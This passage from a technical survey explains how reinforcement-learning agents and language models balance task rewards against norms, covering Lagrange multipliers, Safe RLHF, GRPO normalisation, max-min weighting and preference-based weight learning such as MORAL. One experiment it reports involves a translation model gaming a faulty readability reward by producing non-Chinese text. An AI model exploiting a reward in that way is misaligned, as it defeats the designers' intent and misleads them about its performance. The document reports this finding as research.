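The researchers used learned multipliers to train an agent that met five requirements and reached its goal. This is strong evidence that a coarse grid is a poor way to find weights for several norms, although the agents with fixed weights trained for 3 million steps and the agent with five requirements trained for 10 million. That agent also succeeded only after the researchers added a further constraint to keep it working on the task. They didn't retrain an agent with the final multipliers held fixed, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better weights from the benefit of weights that change during training.

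### Several budgets at once

If an agent takes a long time to learn how to comply, its multiplier can become so large that it destabilises training. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ)).

Training adjusts the numbers zₖ, one per norm, and the task gets whatever weight is left over. Rescaling the weights doesn't change which policies are best, but it affects training because the size of a neural network's learning steps depends on the size of its rewards. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ for the same reason.

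Roy and colleagues tested the rescaling by giving an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replacing it with an achievable one after 7.5 million steps. Training remained stable with rescaling, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the network's value estimates diverged and performance collapsed.

Rescaling leaves less weight for the task when several norms are over budget. With five requirements, the agent complied with all of them but never learned to reach the goal. The researchers solved this by making the task a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The multiplier for this constraint rose as long as the agent fell short. They also applied that multiplier to the ordinary task reward, which gives the agent credit for getting closer to the goal, and learning became much faster.

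Such a constraint can't help if the norms' budgets are impossible to meet. If two norms conflict so that the agent must violate one of them in every run, and both have a budget of zero, both multipliers grow forever. The agent violates whichever norm has the smaller multiplier at the time, so it keeps switching between them. If the first norm's multiplier has twice the step size, the agent violates that norm in one third of its runs and the other in two thirds, so the step sizes rank the norms even though nobody chose that ranking. A designer who cares which norm the agent violates has to specify it, for example by setting a looser budget for the less important one.

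A budget can also be possible to meet, but only with a large loss of task value. If the long way has 0.01 expected violations of norm 1, the best policy within budgets of 0 and 0.5 is to take the detour half the time and stay parked otherwise, with a task value of 3.5. Raising the first budget to 0.01 again allows the mix of detour and long way, which has a task value of 5.5. The ordinary update would be slow to reveal this problem, because at a step size of 0.8 each round on the long way adds only 0.008 to λ₁, which has to reach 400 before the robot prefers to stay parked.

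One safeguard is to cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* sets the cap at the largest tested weight up to which agents still earn more than 75% of the reward they earn without a penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. With a cap, the agent may exceed its budget, but it doesn't have to abandon the task.

### Helpful and harmless language models

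Dai, Pan and colleagues applied multipliers to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Usually a single reward model, fitted to people's comparisons, scores every answer. Dai and colleagues fitted two models. One scores how helpful an answer is, and the other assigns it a cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

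Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. That is hard to enforce, so the researchers limited the average cost instead, which lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones. For example, two answers with costs of −3 and 2 have an acceptable average of −0.5.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%. The multiplier wasn't the only cause, because each round also added new human judgments and the last two added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 isolates the multiplier's effect better. Low and high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

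If training always found the best policy and the multiplier settled at some value, a fixed weight of that value should do as well. The advantage must therefore come from changing the weight during training, from a good value that the seven weights missed, or from chance, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Later work focuses on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires that every policy the model tries during training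 also meet the constraints. An ordinary multiplier can't ensure this because it rises only after the agent has violated a constraint.

### When standardised rewards change the weights

Many developers now train large models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt or situation, and GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

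Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if the designer combines the task reward and the penalties before standardising the total, a norm's influence depends on how much violations vary within the group as well as on its multiplier. The standard deviation of violations is 0.5 if half of 100 attempts violate a norm, but about 0.1 if only one does. The same multiplier therefore has about a fifth of the influence in the second case, assuming the spread of the total stays the same. Changing one multiplier also changes that spread, and therefore the influence of every other objective.

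Their solution is to standardise the task reward and each penalty separately, then apply the multipliers. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots controlled by vision-language models. The drawback is that a multiplier no longer gives the penalty for a violation in units of task reward. In the group where half of the attempts violate the norm, each violation lowers an attempt's score by 2 times the multiplier, and in the group with a single violation it lowers the score by about 10 times the multiplier.

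Girgis and colleagues tested the method on NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving cars. They asked for 99% compliance with three norms: causing no collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives results for the first two norms and for progress along the route in real scenes. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training method | No collisions caused | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
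|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Multipliers, total standardised | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Multipliers, each part standardised | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

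With fixed weights, the cars made more progress but drove less safely than before training. All three methods with multipliers did better overall than the fixed weights, though the researchers tried only two sets of these. The synthetic scenes test whether a car can recover from mistakes, and PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't use group scores, did best in them. No method reached 99% on either norm in the table, but these were test scenes, and a budget applies to the situations the agent trains on.

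The researchers also trained language models on school maths problems, with short answers as the task and correct answers as a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 76.8% for a rival method without learned multipliers and 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian.

### A reputation that scales the reward

A multiplier responds to the average over many runs, while *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) responds to what the agent has done in the current run. The method combines written rules with norms learned from data. It summarises the agent's record as a reputation w between 0 and 1 and uses it to scale the task reward.

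At each step, HAVA measures the distance d between the agent's action and the nearest action that the norms allow. The action's compliance is max((τ − d)/τ, 0), where τ is the distance at which it drops to zero. HAVA calculates this separately for the written and the learned norms and takes the lower result, δ. The new reputation is

w′ = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ).

A violation therefore lowers the reputation at once, while compliance restores it slowly at first and then faster. The parameter α sets the speed of recovery. Going from 0 to 1 takes 4 compliant steps at α = 10, 15 at α = 0.5 and 45 at α = 0.1.

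The agent receives positive task rewards multiplied by w′ and negative ones multiplied by 2 − w′. When its reputation is zero, positive rewards become zero and negative rewards double. The reputation is part of the state, so the agent can take it into account when planning. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a written rule, HAVA executes a permitted one instead, so the agent can violate only the learned norms.

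The researchers tested HAVA on a simulated car that had to cross a busy junction. The written rules covered the speed limit and right of way. The learned norms described how drivers normally accelerate and brake, though the "human" drivers were also simulated. Those drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With α at 10 or 0.5, the car took about 200, which was too fast. With α at 0.1, it took about 225, and its speed was outside the normal range by an average of 0.8 km/h. The difference between its speeds and those of the simulated drivers was not statistically significant.

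With the written rules alone, the car accelerated abruptly and crossed in 150 steps. With the learned norms alone, it took about 160 steps and drove through without giving way. So both kinds of norm were necessary. However, the close match with the drivers is less impressive because the researchers tried three values of α and picked the one that produced it.

Varys and colleagues set α and τ by hand, and HAVA has no budget that would correct a poor choice. But HAVA isn't sensitive to the scale of the task rewards, because it multiplies them instead of subtracting a penalty.

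How much reward an agent loses through a violation depends on what it earns before its reputation recovers. In a small grid world where the agent earned 100 points at its goal and a norm protected the lawn, the best of three routes at α = 10 was the one with the most serious violation, because the agent had regained its reputation by the time it arrived. The route that avoided the lawn became the best only at α = 1.2 or below. Further violations also reduce the reward only slightly for an agent that has just lost its reputation, since they only delay its recovery, whereas a multiplier applies the same penalty to each violation.

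## Raising the weight of the objective that lags behind

A multiplier requires a violation budget, and a designer may have no good reason to pick one number over another. The designer can avoid budgets by instead making the agent do as well as possible on the objective it does worst on. The weight of an objective then rises when the agent's performance on it lags behind its performance on the others.

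### The best guarantee for the worst-served objective

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state the target as

maximise over π: the smallest of J₁(π), J₂(π), …, Jₙ(π),

where Jₖ(π) is policy π's long-run total on objective k. An ordinary learning algorithm can't maximise the smallest total directly, because there is no way to split it into a reward for each step. It can maximise a weighted sum, so the researchers look for weights that lead to the same result.

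Let L(w) be the highest weighted sum of the objectives that any policy can reach with nonnegative weights w that sum to 1. A weighted average is never below the smallest number in it, so no policy can guarantee more than L(w) on every objective. Park and colleagues prove that the minimum of L(w) over all weights equals the highest score that a policy can guarantee on every objective, so the right weights are those that minimise L(w).

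Suppose an agent has three policies, with task value and compliance both scaled from 0 to 1. The last three columns give each policy's score at three task weights, with the rest of the weight on compliance.

| Policy | Task | Compliance | Score at 0.2 | Score at 4/9 | Score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.444 | **0.8** |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.62 | **0.644** | 0.68 |
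| Careful | 0.2 | 1 | **0.84** | **0.644** | 0.36 |

The ceiling is 0.84 at a task weight of 0.2 and 0.8 at a task weight of 0.8. It is lowest where the balanced and careful policies tie. At task weight w, the balanced policy scores 0.6 + 0.1w and the careful policy scores 1 − 0.8w. These are equal at w = 4/9, so the best guarantee is about 0.644.

Each policy's score is a straight line in w, and L is the highest of these lines at each w. L is therefore piecewise linear and convex, a valley made of straight segments, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. The slope of each segment is the best policy's task value minus its compliance. At w = 0.2, for example, the best policy is the careful one, with a task value of 0.2 and a compliance of 1. The slope is −0.8, so raising the task weight lowers L. Moving downhill means raising the weight of the objective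 on which the current best policy scores lower.

Even the right weights don't determine which policy the agent should use. At w = 4/9 it may choose either the balanced policy, which guarantees only 0.6, or the careful one, which guarantees only 0.2. To reach 0.644 on both objectives, it has to use the balanced policy eight times out of nine and the careful policy otherwise. The delivery robot had the same problem when its budget required a coin toss.

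Park and colleagues solve this with a small bonus for varying actions. In this example, a bonus with a factor of 0.01 moves the task weight from 0.444 to about 0.468, and the agent then mixes the two policies in the right proportion.

The guarantee applies only to averages over many runs. In each run, the worst-served objective gets either 0.6 or 0.2, for an average of 0.556. If the agent always used the balanced policy, the worst-served objective would get 0.6 every time.

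### Learning the weights from experience

Park and colleagues' algorithm works without the environment's probabilities. It trains a neural network to estimate long-run rewards at the current weights. To find out how to change the weights to lower L, it makes copies of the network, trains each one briefly with slightly different weights, and fits a line to their estimates of L by linear regression. It then moves the weights in the direction in which the line falls. In the researchers' tests, about 20 copies gave a good enough estimate of the slope.

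The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated traffic light with four objectives, each a penalty for waiting time on one road into a junction. More cars came from the north and south than from the east and west. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The total penalty on the worst-served road was 1,455, compared with 2,397 for an agent with equal weights and 1,837 for a version of an earlier fairness method. When the researchers switched off the weight updates, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

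This is good evidence that equal weights work badly on a busy road. But the researchers didn't compare their agent with one that used tuned fixed weights, so the result doesn't show that weights have to change during training.

Their other main test provides even less evidence about weights. An agent had to collect one item of a first type and three of a second type in a maze. It collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average with learned weights, and 0.76 and 2.56 with equal weights. In this maze, one policy is best for both types, so it is best under any positive weights. The learned weights must therefore have helped with the learning itself.

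### Why the scale decides the outcome

The max-min target compares task value and norm violations as plain numbers, though they are not as easy to compare as waiting times on four roads. Suppose the designer scores compliance from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The three policies become (1, 0), (0.7, 1.2) and (0.2, 2). The best guarantee is now 0.8, which the agent reaches by using the fast policy one time in three and the balanced policy otherwise. Its compliance has fallen from 0.644 to 0.4 on the old scale.

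Neither of the obvious scales works well for the delivery robot. If each norm's total is minus the number of violations, it can't exceed zero. Taking the long way and staying parked then both have a worst total of zero, so they tie on the target even though only the long way delivers the parcel.

The designer could instead scale all three objectives from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest task value or no violations. The best mixture is then to drive straight through the crowd on three trips in eight and go the long way on the rest, which gives 0.625 on every objective. The robot cuts off pedestrians because the target gives no credit for raising one norm's score above the lowest score.

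Park and colleagues point out that multiplying the objectives by different factors before taking the smallest makes other trade-offs reachable. A designer can use those factors to protect pedestrians, but choosing them means setting priorities by hand again, with factors instead of weights.

### Steps that harm no objective

A neural network learns in small steps, and an algorithm can choose new weights for each of them. For every objective, it computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the network's parameters improves that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2009, looks for the weights cᵢ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

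minimise ‖c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ‖², where no cᵢ is negative and all of them add up to 1.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the task's gradient is (3, −1) and the norm's is (−1, 1). Multiplying the step by an objective's gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives the rate at which that objective improves. Equal weights give the step (1, 0), which improves the task at a rate of 3 and worsens compliance at a rate of 1. The shortest combination, with weights of 0.3 for the task and 0.7 for the norm, gives the step (0.2, 0.4), which improves both at a rate of 0.2.

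This works for any number of objectives. If one objective improved more slowly than the squared length of the step, shifting some weight to it would shorten the step, so the step couldn't have been the shortest. If the shortest length is zero, no small step improves every objective at once, and training stops at what is called a Pareto stationary point.

The method can't express a priority among norms. In the example, the norm received a weight of 0.7 because its gradient was shorter, not because it mattered more. Where training stops also depends on where it starts. An agent that has already learned the fast policy has the highest possible task value, so it can't comply more without losing some of that value. The method doesn't allow this loss, so compliance stays at zero. Ranking the norm above the task would require allowing it.

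### A cheaper version for language models

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness, one for safety and one for the correct format. Calculating a separate gradient for each reward takes a lot of compute when the model has billions of parameters. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) estimate that finding the weights from separate gradients takes about 10¹² operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, while their method, PAMA, takes about ten.

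PAMA replaces the gradients with advantages. An answer's advantage on a reward is how much better than expected it scores. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum closest to zero. For a single answer, this puts all the weight on the reward with the smallest advantage. If an answer is 2 points better than expected on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, its combined advantage is 0.5. If it is worse than expected on safety, its combined advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that answer.

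He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA reaches a Pareto stationary point under certain conditions. They tested it on three models with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, each with one reward for length and another for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. In each case, the training curves show higher rewards for PAMA than for a fixed weighted sum or an approximate version of multiple-gradient descent. However, they did not compare PAMA with a range of tuned weights, and the fixed weighted sum they used did surprisingly badly. On the smallest model, this sum barely lengthened film reviews, which should be an easy objective.

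PAMA did much worse in an independent test. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented it, since its code wasn't public, and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. The model solved 34 to 38% of the problems with PAMA, compared with at least 75% with fixed weights.

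The reimplementation may have caused the failure, but PAMA's rule could also explain part of it. Once every answer gets the maximum score on one reward, no answer is better than expected on it, so the smallest advantage is zero and learning stops on the other rewards too.

### Giving more weight to objectives that help the others

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The simpler one keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the balance between the objectives unchanged. The factor rises when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of results that no earlier version had matched.

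With GRPO, the factor shouldn't affect training, because standardising the rewards cancels any number that multiplies all of them. The method's gains with GRPO may therefore be due to chance, unless the researchers' version leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The results were mixed in any case. With equal weights, for example, the factor raised clarity from 93.5% to 95.5% but lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5%.

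The second method does change the balance. At each step, it computes

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

which is high if objective i has a large gradient that points the same way as the others. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential function of Iᵢ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The reasoning is that a large gradient means there is still much to learn, and a shared direction means that learning it helps the other objectives.

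When a norm conflicts with the task, this rule moves the weights in the wrong direction. With the gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 1) from the earlier example, I is 6 for the task and −2 for the norm, so the rule raises the task's weight and lowers the norm's. Multiple-gradient descent, by contrast, gave the norm more than twice the task's weight.

In the maths experiment, the weight for conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight for accuracy kept rising. The researchers compared this method with three sets of fixed weights. One favoured accuracy, one weighted all the objectives equally, and one favoured conciseness and clarity. Their earlier test of the simpler method included models trained with the same three sets, but with a constant learning rate and other settings that they later changed. The table gives the range for each group of three, averaged over the best versions of the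 model during training.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Adaptive | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| GRPO | Fixed, same settings | 83.0–83.6% | 831–861 | 94.8–96.0% |
| GRPO | Fixed, earlier settings | 83.2–83.7% | 650–701 | 93.5–97.0% |
| REINFORCE | Adaptive | 80.2% | 1,202 | 86.8% |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, same settings | 75.5–76.4% | 1,336–1,375 | 82.5–85.0% |
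| REINFORCE | Fixed, earlier settings | 77.8–79.8% | 676–872 | 97.7–99.4% |
| RLOO | Adaptive | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |
| RLOO | Fixed, same settings | 81.5–83.0% | 824–1,100 | 90.5–94.0% |
| RLOO | Fixed, earlier settings | 82.0–83.0% | 565–720 | 94.0–96.7% |

REINFORCE and RLOO are two other algorithms that improve a policy directly. Under the same settings, adaptive weights did better than fixed ones on almost every measure. But most of this advantage disappeared under the earlier settings. With GRPO, the best fixed weights came within a percentage point of the adaptive ones on accuracy and clarity, and the answers were the same length. With REINFORCE, equal fixed weights lost 0.4 points of accuracy but raised clarity from 86.8% to 99.4% and shortened the answers by more than a quarter. So the training settings mattered at least as much as the weights, and the study doesn't show that adaptive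 weights beat fixed weights in a well-tuned run.

Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on two other models, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. The method works best when the objectives can improve together, but the choice of weights also matters least in that case.

### Rewards with a larger spread count for more

Even fixed weights may not have the effect the designer intended. Girgis and colleagues found that under GRPO a penalty's influence depends on how much violations vary within a group of attempts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general rule. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the signal the model learns from is

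(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the total).

Suppose helpfulness and safety scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 5 and 1, and the designer gives both a weight of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Its correlation is 0.98 with helpfulness and 0.20 with safety, because the wider spread of the helpfulness scores has the same effect as a larger weight.

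MO-GRPO removes it by standardising each reward separately, as Girgis and colleagues do. Both correlations are then 0.71. Each reward's weight therefore depends on its spread. A reward that varies little gets a larger weight, however well the model already does on it.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the model often produced text that wasn't Chinese but got high readability scores. The researchers then added a large penalty for such output to the readability reward. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini compares the translations with those of the model before this training.

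| Method | Not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, repaired reward | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO, repaired reward | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO did far better than GRPO with the faulty reward, but only slightly better once the reward was repaired. In another test, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and kept them fixed. This worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO, and they conclude that a reasonable scale is what matters. Well-chosen fixed weights can therefore provide most of the benefit, at least while the training data stay similar. Reward spreads differ between types of text, so scales measured on one set of texts are unreliable for another.

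Giving objectives equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. When the rewards were a general quality score and a conflicting penalty for the wrong length, MO-GRPO moved one model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers regard staying close to the original model as the right result here, but a designer who cared more about one of the two rewards would not.

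Normalising also erases any priority the designer expressed through the size of a reward. Multiplying the safety penalty by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100, so the model learns from the same signal as before. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weights can be a problem when one objective matters more, as with safety and style. The designer can apply weights after normalising, but the result is still a weighted sum. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to such sums because a high enough score for usefulness can offset a severe violation.

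### When one reward is easier than another

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, normalises each reward in the same way and then rescales the combined signal across the whole batch of prompts. It starts from a different problem, however, because GRPO can lose information when it adds up rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model makes two attempts, and each can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the attempts scores of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives them the same scores, although the better attempt succeeded on both counts. With separate normalisation, the scores in the second case are −1.41 and 1.41.

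Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on several tasks. In one, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools. Its accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and it used the right format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 76.3%. Other developers have since adopted the method, for example to train models that write image prompts (*APE*, 2026) and models that search for information (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026).

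For maths problems, the researchers rewarded models for answering correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn, so the models learned it first and initially became less accurate. The researchers then kept the weight for correctness at 1 and lowered the weight for length. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5 and rose clearly only at 0.25. They report that GDPO gave a better balance than GRPO at every weight. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a comparison with tuned fixed weights, but it covers only four values of a single weight.

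Changing the reward worked better than changing the weight. The model received credit for brevity only if its answer was also correct. The table shows the results on AIME for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

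Under this condition, GDPO made the model more accurate than it had been before training, though more of its answers were too long. Lowering the length weight now also had a steady effect instead of a sudden one.

A designer could use the same kind of condition for norms, and would then have no weights to choose. If the delivery robot earned its task reward only on trips without a violation, the long way would earn 4 points and every other policy would earn nothing. Even with a 1% risk of a violation, the long way would earn 3.96 points on average, so the robot wouldn't stay parked. But after one violation, further violations on the same trip wouldn't reduce its reward any further.

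## Learning the weights from people's judgments

All the methods so far need someone to write down a target, such as a ranking, a budget or a scale for comparing objectives. Many people couldn't say how much delay is worth accepting to avoid cutting off one pedestrian. But they could watch two delivery runs and say which they prefer, and an algorithm can infer weights from enough of these choices.

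*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines such choices with demonstrations. The demonstrations show what each norm requires, and the choices show how much weight each should get.

### From demonstrations to weights

MORAL works in six steps:

1. Learn a reward from each expert's recorded runs. One neural network imitates the expert, while a second learns to tell the imitator's actions from the expert's. The second network ends up giving high scores to actions the expert would take, and these scores become the reward.
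2. Divide each reward by the total that its own imitator earns, so that the rewards have similar scales.
3. Start with a probability distribution that treats all weights within a fixed range as equally likely.
4. Train an agent for a while on the weighted sum, using the average weights of the distribution.
5. Show a person two of the agent's recent runs and ask which is better.
6. Update the distribution and return to step 4.

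The designer can add a hand-written task reward as a further objective. Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights and with a bonus for varying actions, the best policy is the one that is closest, on a weighted average, to the experts' behaviour. Each weight therefore determines how much one expert's example counts.

### What one answer changes

The update needs a model of how people choose. MORAL uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person with weights w prefers run A to run B is

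P(A over B | w) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

How often a person chooses the better run depends only on the difference between the two scores. They choose it 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1 point and 88% if it is ahead by 2. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

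Suppose the delivery robot's designer considers two candidates for (w₁, w₂) equally likely. A person watches the robot drive straight through the crowd, then watches it take the detour, and prefers the detour.

| Candidate | Probability before | Score: straight | Score: detour | Chance of choosing the detour | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
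| (2, 1) | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

A single answer raises the average weight on norm 1 from 1.25 to 1.79. This is above the threshold of 1.5, so the robot takes the detour.

The scale of the rewards determines how much one answer counts. If every score were ten times as large, the same answer would leave the first candidate with a probability of about two in a billion, so one mistaken answer could rule out the right weights. The rescaling in step 2 reduces this risk.

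MORAL also chooses which pair of runs to show, looking for one where either answer would rule out many of the possible weights. Straight against detour is a good pair because the two candidates predict different answers. Detour against long way is useless, since both candidates predict an 88% chance that the detour is chosen. The published formula is flawed because it would give its highest score to two identical runs, for which every candidate predicts an even split. Selecting pairs with the simplified choice model that MORAL uses for its updates would avoid this. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) selects the pair whose answer should provide the most information about the weights, so identical runs score zero.

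### Rescuing people and delivering packages

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, with a program answering the questions instead of a person.

In the first, six people are lost in a burning building. The agent has 75 steps to escort them out, and it earns its task reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. It learned the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. The program always chose the run that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The table compares MORAL with a 2017 version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a single reward network.

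| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward network | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

After only ten comparisons, MORAL's agent was already saving everyone, though it spent less time at the extinguisher. This result overstates MORAL's advantage over the other method, because MORAL started with the demonstrations and the written task reward. It only had to find the balance between two objectives, while the other method had to learn the objectives themselves from the comparisons.

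In the second world, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles without breaking vases. One set of demonstrations showed helping and another showed cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The program picked whichever run came closer to a desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. The researchers trained a new agent for each ratio they tested. Most agents matched the requested ratio closely with 25 comparisons, while the single reward network matched the ratios only loosely with 5,000.

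### What came after MORAL

MORAL learns its rewards once and then keeps them fixed. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, ran it in simulations of robots and a lunar lander, and found that its results on a hopping robot peaked halfway through training and then declined. They suggest that the agent had reached situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where the learned rewards were unreliable.

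LEMUR needs no demonstrations. It learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and keeps correcting it during training. It did better than MORAL and came closest to an agent that knew the teachers' true rewards. But LEMUR trains six policies with different weights, and the researchers scored it for each teacher using the policy that served that teacher best, while MORAL had only one policy for both teachers. Compared with another method that also had six policies, LEMUR covered a clearly better range of trade-offs in only one of four environments.

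LEMUR also doesn't infer how much each teacher should count, but leaves people to choose among the finished policies. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent make this choice itself by switching between trained policies according to users' reactions, such as facial expressions. They present no experiments, and they concede that the agent has to misbehave before anyone can react.

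Another approach, used in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to give a set of weights with each comparison and ask which run is better under them. A program can answer easily, but a person would have to judge which run is better if safety counted for 70%, which is hardly easier than choosing the weights directly.

### What choices leave open

A person's choice between two runs gives information only about how the runs differ. The straight route and the detour both cross the courtyard once, so choosing between them reveals nothing about w₂. To learn that weight, the designer has to show someone a run that goes the long way. MORAL takes its pairs from the agent's own recent runs, so if the robot never goes the long way, no one is asked to compare it with another route. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave the agent with weights that are only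 locally best, and suggest a separate policy for exploring.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) works out how varied the pairs of runs must be if the objectives, as well as the weights, have to be learned from comparisons. In its model, when runs differ in ten features, the pairs must include at least 55 distinct kinds of difference. Even with unlimited answers, the comparisons determine only the total value of each run. With three or more objectives, infinitely many ways of dividing that total fit the answers equally well. A designer could train an agent on the total but couldn't tell which part of it came from the norm about pedestrians.

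People may also overlook a feature. Someone watching the clock might choose the straight run without noticing the pedestrians, and the ordinary update would then lower w₁. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature in each question a number for how much it influences the answer. If that number is zero for pedestrians, the answer does not change w₁. But the program sets these numbers in advance, based on an assumption about what the person will notice.

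Inconsistent answers leave the distribution wider than consistent ones do. Suppose the person sees the same two runs again. If they choose the detour a second time, the probability of the weights (2, 1) rises from 0.86 to 0.97. If they now choose the straight route, it falls to 0.65 rather than 0.5, because contradictory answers favour weights under which the two runs score almost the same. If w₁ could take any value, they would favour 1.5, where the routes tie. The model can't distinguish a careless person from one who is nearly indifferent.

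Peschl and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers by replacing some of 50 answers with random ones. With 10% random answers, the agents matched the requested ratios much less well, but the error grew more slowly as the percentage rose further. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. Human errors are probably harder to handle than random ones, though, because people can make the same mistake. If everyone overlooks the pedestrians, more answers only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong weights.

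Drago and colleagues argue that some people who can't decide between two runs are being rational, since one run may be faster and the other safer, with neither better overall. They therefore allow four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The last answer shows where the objectives conflict. Researchers lose that information when they force a choice or discard the pair. However, fitting the weights becomes harder, because an algorithm can get stuck on a poor solution.

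### Separating what a norm means from how much it counts

Two people may both prefer the straight route for different reasons. One may not think passing close to a pedestrian counts as cutting them off, while the other thinks it does but doesn't mind. Their overall choices look the same, because halving the penalty has the same effect on the score as halving the weight.

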